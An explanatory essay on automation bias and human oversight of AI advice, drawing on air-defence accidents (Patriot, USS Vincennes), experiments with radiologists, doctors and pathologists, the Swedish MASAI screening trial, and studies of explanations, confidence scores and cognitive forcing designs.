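# Trust, dependence and accountability when people rely on AI advice

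## What relying on machine advice involves

A decision-support system is software that ranks, predicts or recommends while a person formally makes the decision. Hospitals use such software to mark suspicious areas on X-ray images, police forces use it to compare a photograph with a database of faces, and armed forces use it to sort sensor data and propose targets. How much control the person has in practice depends on whether they check the advice, what they can check it against, and whether they could have reached a sound judgment without it. Psychologists and engineers were studying these questions long before the current generation of AI, mostly in aviation, industrial plants and air defence.

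Two air-defence accidents show that people can go wrong either by acting on a machine's output or by acting against it. In Iraq in 2003, crews of the US Army's Patriot missile system fired on friendly aircraft that the software had classified as enemy missiles. In the Persian Gulf in 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner while the ship's computers held data that contradicted what the crew believed. Neither system was AI in today's sense, since both ran on rules that engineers had written in advance. But as with modern systems, a machine interpreted the sensor data and a person decided under time pressure.

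### The Patriot shootings

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait and killed both men on board. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, describes how this happened. The Patriot computer compared radar tracks with a profile of an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. Its programmers had made that profile very broad to cover the many such missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado's descent fitted it. The crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them, and they had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The battery sent the aircraft an electronic Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft answers automatically. It received no reply, and the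 crew fired.

The query was hardly an independent check on the computer, which already counted a missing IFF reply among the signs of a hostile missile, so the silence mostly repeated evidence used in the classification. The silence also had innocent causes. The inquiry board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault its crew did not know about, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

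In April 2003, a second Patriot shooting killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the military's finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an incoming Iraqi missile. Agreement among several people is weak protection against a mistaken identification if they all work from the same kind of display.

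The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside advisers to the US secretary of defense, reviewed both shootings in its report on Patriot's performance. It found that the system's largely automatic operating protocol, which would suit a heavy missile attack, did not fit this war. In the 30 days of the campaign, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Suppose, for illustration, that the software had misread one sortie in 10,000. It would have marked about four friendly aircraft as missiles, against nine real ones. An operator who trusted every alarm would then have been wrong roughly three times in ten, even though the software rarely misread an aircraft. The Board recommended more operator involvement and control.

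Over-trust is only part of the explanation. The British board listed eight contributory factors, and training to trust the system was part of one of them. That training was also policy, not a lapse by individuals. The Pentagon news story *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation concluded the crew had fired in accordance with existing procedures and rules of engagement. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, add that in some of the incidents Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode, which required a person to confirm the engagement. A person did confirm it, so the requirement for human approval did not save the aircraft.

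### Iran Air Flight 655

The Vincennes carried AEGIS, a naval air-defence system with capabilities close to Patriot's. On 3 July 1988 the ship was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. Seven minutes later two missiles from the Vincennes destroyed the airliner with about 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) draws on the ship's data tapes, so investigators could compare what the consoles showed each second with what the crew said.

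The tapes show that the airliner climbed from take-off until the missiles struck. But in the last half minute or so before the order to fire, the petty officer who passed on track information announced that it was descending, although his own console would have shown a steady climb. The captain's chief adviser on air threats did not look at the console directly in front of him before repeating this to the captain. He later explained that he had worked with the men who made the reports and "had no reason to doubt them". Another officer had stood up and called out that the contact might be a commercial flight, and the captain had raised his hand in acknowledgement. Navy medical specialists thought that stress had led the petty officer to unconsciously distort the data to fit what he already believed, which they called "scenario fulfillment".

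He believed the contact was an F-14 fighter, partly because of a machine reading. An identification operator had set his IFF receiver to the area of the airfield as Flight 655 took off, and left it there for almost 90 seconds. The receiver's range setting did not follow the aircraft automatically. It picked up a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, but the investigators thought the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The ship's main computer never attached that code to the airliner, but the crew had accepted the receiver's misleading reading and then neglected the computer's correct one.

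The official record does not support two later, simpler accounts of the case. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that AEGIS identified the aircraft as civilian, and *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) goes further, presenting the case as a crew rejecting a correct identification. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that nobody had ever claimed AEGIS could tell what type of aircraft it was following, and that people still had to decide this. The radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. AEGIS held the correct altitude and IFF code, but a person had to work out what they meant, and the large screens in front of the captain could not display altitude in real time.

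It is also uncertain how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it, because the contact was closing on the ship and had not answered repeated warnings, and the captain had less than five minutes to decide. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, judged that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data for tactical information. If he was right, the Vincennes is a case of too little reliance on a machine, though the crew ignored data rather than advice.

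### Trust, reliance and their errors

Reliance is acting on a system's output, whatever one feels about the system. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a person or system will serve one well where one is vulnerable to its failure. Either can occur without the other. A soldier ordered to follow a display relies on it even if he thinks it worthless, and a doctor may think highly of a program she never has time to open. Questionnaires mostly measure trust, not the reliance that leads to accidents. A survey in which people report healthy scepticism is therefore poor evidence of what they will do when they have only a minute to decide.

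Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than its accuracy warrants and checking it too little. It produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, the person acts on wrong machine advice, as the Patriot crews did. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a driver stops watching the road and the car's software fails to detect an obstacle. Omission errors are harder to notice afterwards because the machine gave no false information.

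The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, the rejection of machine advice that one would have done better to follow. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin point out that the two are not ends of a single scale. Someone with automation bias will not be averse to the machine, but someone without it need not be averse either and may simply use the system well. Using it well is called appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This is demanding because the person does not know, when deciding, whether the advice is right. They have to judge from something other than the advice itself, such as a second instrument, their own reading of the case, or knowledge of where the machine tends to fail.

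To show automation bias, one has to show that the person had contrary evidence within reach and did not look at it or did not weigh it. A bad outcome is not enough, because a person who follows a system that is right nine times in ten will sometimes follow it into a mistake, and may have acted sensibly every time. The neglected console on the Vincennes would be an example if the man in front of it had been deferring to a machine, but he was deferring to his colleagues. The Patriot crew had much less evidence within reach, since they were cut off from other sources and had a minute to act.

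### Why people who monitor machines miss their errors

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a classic article about industrial plants and flight decks, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate a task because they regard the human operator as unreliable. They then leave that same operator to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Human oversight, in which a person monitors a system and can correct or stop it, therefore gives people work they do badly. Even a motivated person cannot keep effective watch for much more than half an hour over a display on which almost nothing happens. Taking over requires practised skill and an up-to-date understanding of the process, and both fade when the machine does the work. If engineers installed the computer because it weighs more factors, faster, than a person can, the operator cannot follow the computation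 in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, in which the operator rarely has to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested the monitoring problem experimentally. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes the set-up. Eighty student volunteers flew a basic flight simulator. Half had only instruments, and half had the same kind of instruments plus a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. The experimenters told both groups that the instruments were 100% reliable. The computer was very reliable, but it sometimes failed to announce an event or gave a wrong recommendation. The group without the computer did better. Participants with the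 computer missed events that it did not announce, and they followed its recommendations even when the instruments contradicted them.

The aid took no information away, so everyone in the aided group could have matched the unaided group by reading the dials. But it changed whether people looked at the dials and whether they acted on what they saw. The participants were students in a simulator with no lives at stake, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a cockpit. However, training did not prevent misplaced reliance among the Patriot and Vincennes crews, who were professionals.

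More accurate machines can make automation bias worse. In a 2016 review that Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin quote, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid of constant high accuracy than with one whose accuracy varied. This fits Bainbridge's argument. Users stay alert when a machine errs often, but after a long run of correct answers they learn that checking is usually a waste of time.

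### When a reviewer improves on the machine

A machine with a human reviewer may still perform as well as or better than a person working alone, depending on how often the machine errs, how many of its errors the reviewer catches, and how many of its correct answers the reviewer wrongly changes.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases with yes-or-no answers, a machine is right in 900, and a reviewer working alone would be right in 800. If the reviewer sees the machine's answers and can override them, she might wrongly override 45 (5%) of its correct answers and catch 30 of its 100 errors.

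| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right (900 cases) | 855 correct | 45 wrong |
| Machine wrong (100 cases) | 70 wrong | 30 correct |

The total is 855 + 30 = 885 correct answers, 85 more than the reviewer alone and 15 fewer than the machine alone. Because she spoils 45 of the machine's correct answers, she would have to catch more than 45 of its errors to improve on it. Even if she caught none, the pair would get 855 right, compared with her 800 alone. A hospital or an army that compares the pair only with the unaided person will therefore report a success and may never notice that the review makes the results less accurate than the machine's alone.

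The same reasoning works for any figures. Let *a* be the machine's accuracy, *f* the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overrides, and *c* the share of its errors that she catches. The accuracy of the pair is

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*,

and this exceeds *a* only if *c* is greater than *f* × *a*/(1 − *a*). For a machine that is right 90% of the time the last fraction is 9, so a reviewer with a 5% rate of false overrides must catch more than 45% of the errors. At 95% accuracy the fraction is 19, and she must catch more than 95%. At 99% she cannot succeed at all: she would spoil about 50 correct answers, and there are only 10 errors to catch. As machines improve, a reviewer has to become far more selective about when to intervene, or the review lowers the score.

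A reviewer improves on the machine's answers only if she disagrees selectively, in the cases where the machine is more likely to be wrong than she is. If she replaced its answer with her own whenever they differed, she would be back at 800. To choose those cases well, she needs to know about the machine as well as the subject.

The sum counts all mistakes equally, but they are seldom equally serious. If the 30 errors she catches would have killed someone and the 45 she introduces each lead only to a repeat test, the review is well worth having. Reviewers may also serve purposes other than accuracy, such as allowing the person affected by a decision to question whoever made it.

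### Who answers, and the four risks

"Responsibility" can mean several different things. Causal responsibility means having helped cause a harm. Moral responsibility means deserving blame or praise for an outcome, which normally requires that the person knew, or should have known, what they were doing and had some control over it. Legal responsibility means liability under the law, and it can fall on a party that did nothing blameworthy, such as the employer of a careless driver. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone entitled to ask, and to bear the consequences.

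The Vincennes inquiry shows that people can cause harm without being found culpable or facing consequences. Nobody disputed that the crew's missiles destroyed the airliner. Fogarty nevertheless found no negligent or culpable conduct by any American serviceman, and Crowe placed the principal responsibility on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. Crist issued a letter of censure to the officer who had passed on the false altitude, for failing to make sure that his information was accurate, but Crowe recommended against it and the secretary of defense had it withdrawn. The inquiry provided one half of accountability, a detailed public explanation, but not the other half, consequences for a person.

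Relying on a machine's advice carries four ethical risks. People may trust the advice more, or less, than it deserves. They may come to depend on sources they cannot check, which philosophers call epistemic dependence. They may lose the skill to judge alone (deskilling). And when the advice is wrong, it may be unclear who is responsible. In the extreme case there is a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone ought to answer but no one meets the conditions for blame. These risks also make one another worse. A reviewer who has lost her skill, or who cannot see what the advice is based on, will catch fewer of the machine's errors, and it becomes harder to blame her for the ones she misses.

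## How wrong advice changes radiologists' readings of mammograms

Radiologists in breast-screening programmes read many similar X-ray images, nearly all from healthy women, and some now use software that scores the images or marks suspicious areas. A biopsy or a few years of follow-up later shows who had cancer, so researchers can establish when the software was wrong, when the radiologist was wrong, and whether one error led to the other. This makes mammography a good place to measure automation bias in professionals, rather than in students as the 1999 flight-simulator experiment did.

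### An experiment with a simulated AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category in BI-RADS, the standard system for describing breast images. The category helps doctors decide what to do next, such as ordering more tests, but it is not a diagnosis. The radiologists saw a suggested category and a heatmap in what they believed was an AI program, but the experimenters had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the program. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

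| Readers | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the study's publisher, the Radiological Society of North America, the very experienced readers had worked for more than 15 years on average. The inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in a clinic would lead to unnecessary tests for healthy women.

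The strength of the design is that the experimenters chose when the advice would be wrong, and the same readers saw right and wrong advice from the same program in one sitting. Real software is seldom wrong, and its errors are often on images that people also find difficult, so it is hard to tell whether the advice or the image misled the reader. But the readers in this experiment saw a suggestion with every image, so the 60-point gap for inexperienced readers combines the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones in unknown proportions. Only the exact category counted as correct, so an accuracy of 19.8% does not mean that these readers would have missed four cancers in five.

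Accepting every suggestion in the second set would have given 70% correct answers. Applying the table's percentages to those 40 mammograms gives about 62% correct for the inexperienced readers and about 71% for the very experienced. By this estimate, the inexperienced readers made the program's answers worse, while the very experienced readers barely improved them.

Neither result carries over to a clinic, mainly because of the error rate. The experimenters needed enough wrong suggestions to measure how people reacted to them, but a hospital would be unlikely to keep software that was wrong on three mammograms in ten. Radiologists could also react differently to each error in practice, in either direction. A more reliable product might mislead them more often when it does err, as Lyell and Coiera's review suggests. But invented errors may be unlike real ones, and no patient's treatment depended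 on these readings.

### The harm compared with an unaided reading

Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, added the missing comparison in a study of ear infections in children. They showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 people in Sweden: 148 doctors training in general practice, 33 qualified general practitioners and 78 medical students. Participants had 30 seconds per photograph to choose between a normal eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum and an acute infection. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with probability scores that one of the researchers had made up. The scores favoured the correct diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for three.

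With advice, participants' overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%. It rose from 67% to 83% on the 18 photographs with right advice and fell from 41% to 25% on the three with wrong advice. This left a gap of 58 percentage points between the two sets, but 26 of those points were there before participants saw any advice, because the three photographs were harder. The advice accounted for the other 32, half from right advice and half from wrong. If the wrongly labelled mammograms in Dratsch's experiment were also harder than the rest, part of the gap there was not caused by the advice.

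Wrong advice still did considerable harm in the ear study. Without advice, participants had diagnosed the three misleading photographs correctly 322 times. After seeing the wrong scores, they gave up the correct answer in 174 of those cases (54%), although some might have changed their minds on a second look anyway.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested the effect of real mistakes by a commercial AI product. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read them again with the software's marks. In the 14 cases where the software had not marked a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%. Their eyes also came to rest on these images slightly less often, 0.44 times a second compared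 with 0.47. These were omission errors, because the readers had the same evidence as before but no mark drew their attention to it.

By contrast, the readers did better with the software when its error was a false alarm. On 14 images that it had wrongly marked, they correctly cleared 39% with the software and 21% without it. One possible reason is that each mark carried a suspicion score out of 100, and a low score may have reassured them about an area that already worried them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026), a radiology news report, describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when working alone. Only two did so with the software, whose marks on that mammogram scored no more than 35. This was a small pilot study, and the researchers deliberately chose 60 cases that included 28 the software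 had got wrong.

### Written advice, and advice that goes unused

A language model gives reasons for its answer, which might help a doctor spot a mistake or might make the mistake more convincing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. For half of the doctors, the experimenters had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

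The doctors given flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given unaltered ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. These averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice, so the loss in the other three was probably about twice as large. Flawed advice lowered the doctors' scores even though they had taken the course. The trial had no untrained group and no group working without the model, so it cannot show whether the course helped or whether flawed advice was worse than none.

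Doctors also fail to use good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a randomised trial in which doctors scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Either the doctors failed to get its best answers or they did not follow them. In a simulation reported in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026), 231 doctors in Turkish emergency departments looked for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, then saw the output of an AI that was always right. Correct alerts raised the share of subtle cases they caught from 55% to 85%. But in 38% of the cases where doctors had at first seen nothing, they still ordered no scan after the alert. Because the AI was never wrong, the study could not test whether doctors relied on it too much.

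### Anchoring and time pressure

When a doctor estimates a number, she can move part of the way towards the machine's answer instead of adopting it fully. Anchoring is the tendency to give information too much weight because it came first, so that one's own estimate stays too close to it.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, studied this in 28 pathology professionals, most of them with more than 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with the predictions of a working AI. For half of the images in each round they had a ten-second countdown. Rosbach and her colleagues modelled the final estimate as a weighted average:

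final estimate ≈ (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × AI prediction.

A *w* of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a *w* of 1 means she adopted it completely. When the researchers fitted the two weights separately, they got 0.55 for the expert's own estimate and 0.44 for the AI's prediction.

Giving advice nearly half the weight can be sensible. If an adviser is about as accurate as the person being advised and makes different mistakes, averaging their estimates usually reduces the error. But the experts also moved towards the prediction when it was poor, though less strongly. This matters because one kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, and with fewer it may miss a mutation. Suppose a pathologist would have correctly estimated 20% on her own, and the AI predicts 40%. Even without fully accepting the AI's figure, she would end up near 29% with the weights above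 and pass a sample that she would otherwise have rejected.

With the AI's help, the experts' mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But their judgments on the 25% threshold did not improve. In 38 cases an expert abandoned a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one, and in 29 a wrong judgment for the AI's correct one.

Under the countdown, the weight experts gave the AI's prediction rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Experts abandoned 19 correct judgments both with and without the countdown, but the average error in those cases was 28 percentage points with it and 19 without. The case counts are small, and a countdown is a different kind of pressure from a long list of waiting cases.

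Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7%, compared with 54% in the ear study, but most of the difference comes from the denominators. The 7% is 38 out of all 560 assisted readings, including those in which the AI was right or the expert was wrong to begin with. Calculated the same way, the ear study's rate is only 3%, or 174 abandoned answers out of 5,439 readings. A hospital can use the rate across all readings to see how many of its cases are affected, but it needs a rate like the ear study's 54% to judge how well its doctors resist wrong suggestions.

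### How far experience protects

In Dratsch's experiment, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Only five very experienced radiologists took part, but other studies found a similar pattern. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues in which the least experienced radiologists showed automation bias in 41.7% of the cases with manipulated advice, and the most experienced in 30.0%. The pathology professionals also relied less on the AI the more years they had in the job.

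The ear study gave a less clear result. On the three misleading photographs, the accuracy of doctors with at least 11 years' experience fell from 56% to 36%, and that of medical students from 35% to 17%. The experienced doctors lost slightly more percentage points, but with wrong advice they were still more accurate than the students, mainly because they had been more accurate without it. Relative to their accuracy alone, the experienced doctors lost about a third and the students about half, and Hedman and colleagues concluded that the less experienced were misled more often.

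Experience seems to help because experienced readers form their own judgment, which they can compare with the AI's output. The protection is only partial, since the NHS readers, with a median of 14 years' practice, still missed many cancers they had previously caught. Routine work with AI may also erode the skill this protection depends on.

### The Swedish screening trial

Most of these experiments showed doctors far more errors than a good screening tool would. Learning what happens to patients at a real product's error rate requires using the tool in a screening programme. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) did this in Sweden, randomly assigning about 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard. In the other group, a commercial AI first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked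 suspicious areas. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist then read the images scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

According to Sánchez, radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and their reading workload was 44% lower. Finding more cancers is less reassuring if screening also misses more, so the final results cover interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these after a screening that found nothing and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers,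 compared with 73.8% for standard screening. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

Lund University led the trial, and its announcement, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, reports 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 compared with 93. Chance could explain that difference, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did.

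It is less clear how much the women gained. The AI group had 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 found at screening but only 0.2 fewer between screenings. Some of the additional cancers might have come to light only years later, and some might never have caused illness. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither such overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. The meta-analysis *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) points out that the trial is also the only randomised evidence that AI increases detection, and that it covers one country and one product. A much larger but non-randomised German study found a similar rise, from 5.7 to 6.7 cancers per 1,000, according to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

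### Why a misleading tool can still improve care

The MASAI trial compared the results of two complete ways of working, so the AI group's figures already include any cancers that readers missed because the AI had not marked them. The gains were larger than any such losses, but this does not show that the radiologists were free of automation bias.

Whether this happens depends on three quantities. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the tool is wrong, *G* the accuracy that readers gain from right advice, and *H* the accuracy that they lose through wrong advice. The net effect is

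(1 − *e*)*G* − *eH*,

which is positive as long as *e* is smaller than *G*/(*G* + *H*). In the ear study *G* and *H* were both 16 points, so the tool would have helped at any error rate below 50%. It was wrong on one photograph in seven, which gives a net gain of about 11 points, the rise from 64% to 75% that the researchers observed.

The loss may be larger for cancers in mammograms. Taib and colleagues found that readers' detection fell by 32 percentage points when the software had missed the cancer. Suppose its marks raised detection of the other cancers by 8 points. The software would then improve overall detection only if it missed fewer than one cancer in five. If it missed 10%, readers would catch 4 points more of all cancers than they would alone. If it missed 35%, as it did in the set the researchers had assembled, they would catch 6 points fewer, even though they would be equally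 prone to automation bias in both cases.

The sum treats *H* as fixed, but *H* probably grows as a tool improves and its users check less, so halving the error rate may not halve the harm. The error rate also varies from place to place. According to the meta-analysis, the accuracy of AI in a new screening programme could be anywhere from mediocre to excellent, and each programme should test the software on its own patients before relying on it. Even when there is a net gain, some women have a cancer missed that a radiologist working alone would have caught, while others have one found that two radiologists would have missed.

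## Ways of making people check the machine, and how they tested

The Swedish trial compared radiologists who had an AI with radiologists who did not. It had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it could not show whether the radiologists improved on the AI's own decisions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments that had measured the person alone, the machine alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and gave 370 separate results.

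They first compared a person and machine working as a pair with the person alone. A positive result, which they call human augmentation, means that the machine helped. They then compared the pair with whichever of the two had done better alone. A positive result, which they call human-AI synergy, means that the pair did better than either did alone. They put accuracy, error rates and quality scores on one scale using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread.

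On average, pairs of a person and an AI scored 0.64 above people working alone, but 0.23 below whichever of the two did better alone (95% confidence interval: 0.07 to 0.39 below). About 85% of the results came from decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options, as a doctor does when reading a scan or an officer does when choosing a target. In these tasks, pairs scored 0.27 below the better partner. In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, they scored 0.19 above the better partner, but only 34 results came from these tasks and chance could explain the gain. Chance could not explain the difference between the two kinds of task.

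The results also depended on whether the person or the AI did better alone. Where the AI did better, pairs scored 0.54 below it, and where the person did better, pairs scored 0.46 above the person. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. On their own, people identified 81% of birds in photographs, and with the AI they identified 90%, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every 100 photographs. With fake hotel reviews, people were right only 55% of the time on their own and 69% with the AI, so they must have replaced at least four of the AI's correct answers with wrong ones in every 100 reviews. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

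These experiments mostly used older AI that sorted or predicted. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their review for generative AI, which produces text or images, using almost entirely different studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people working with AI scored 0.53 above people alone. But only 171 of the results included a measurement of the AI alone, and in those the pairs scored 0.35 below whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. AI agents searched the literature and extracted the figures for this preprint, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, so some of the numbers may be wrong. However, the researchers found the same pattern in 2024, when they extracted the figures themselves. Results varied widely between experiments in both reviews, so the averages are a poor guide to how any particular hospital or army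 unit will do.

### Explanations

If a machine gives its reasons, someone checking its advice might be able to see when they are bad. Early experiments seemed to support this, because people who saw explanations made better decisions. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in the earlier experiments they reviewed, the AI was much more accurate than the people. In one, it detected fake hotel reviews with 87% accuracy, compared with 51% for people. With a gap that wide, anything that makes people agree with the machine more often will raise their scores, even if they learn nothing from the explanation.

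Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the American law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had counted most towards the answer. Each condition had about 100 online participants.

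On the beer reviews, participants scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also had an explanation. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks, even when a person had prepared them. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, which would happen if they simply made its answers more persuasive. But on the book reviews, explanations helped when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most participants could see its mistakes themselves.

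Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that such failures occur because people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, and checking many explanations takes about as much effort as doing the task. To test this, they asked online participants to find the correct exit from a maze with four exits. A simulated AI suggested one and was right 80% of the time. For half of the 340 participants in the first study, it also highlighted its route. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route passed through a wall.

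The highlighted route reduced how often people accepted wrong suggestions in large mazes, which were hard to solve unaided, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. The researchers gave other participants the same route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which was tedious to follow. These participants accepted more wrong suggestions than those with the highlighted route, and about as many as people with no explanation. Finally, the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion.

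The reasoning can be written as a simple rule. Let *e* be the chance that the advice is wrong, *L* the loss from accepting wrong advice, and *k* the cost of a check that reliably catches the error. Checking is worth the effort only if

*eL* > *k*.

Checking a tool that is wrong once in ten cases can be worth ten times as much effort as checking one that is wrong once in a hundred. By this rule, it can be reasonable to check an accurate tool less often.

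A route through a maze is an unusually good explanation because a person can verify it completely by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. A heatmap on a mammogram shows only which area the software reacted to, so the radiologist still has to do the original task of deciding whether that area is cancer.

### Displayed confidence

A confidence score takes almost no effort to read, and it can help people see which answers to check more carefully. To be useful, it must be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. The model that Bansal and colleagues used for the reviews was poorly calibrated, a common problem with neural networks, and they had to correct its scores before showing them to anyone.

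After the correction, the 25 reviews with the lowest confidence scores in each set of 50 contained seven of the AI's eight errors, so a reviewer could find nearly all of the mistakes by checking half of the answers. She would still have to work out which answers to change, because the AI was right on the other 18. She would also have little reason to check the eighth error, which was among the answers with the highest confidence scores.

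Participants who saw the AI's answers and confidence scores did better than people or the AI alone on all three tasks. No group saw the answers without the scores, so it is unclear how much the scores contributed. In another condition, the researchers drew attention to the case for the alternative answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. Participants then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. Across the 106 experiments in the 2024 review, neither displayed confidence nor explanations significantly affected how well people and AI did together.

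### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach is to make people think before they can accept the machine's answer. Hospitals already use checklists and diagnostic pauses for this purpose, and researchers call these cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them with 199 online participants, who looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the photographs.

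In the first forcing design, participants decided first and could revise their decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. For comparison, some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and others had no AI. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient.

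| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

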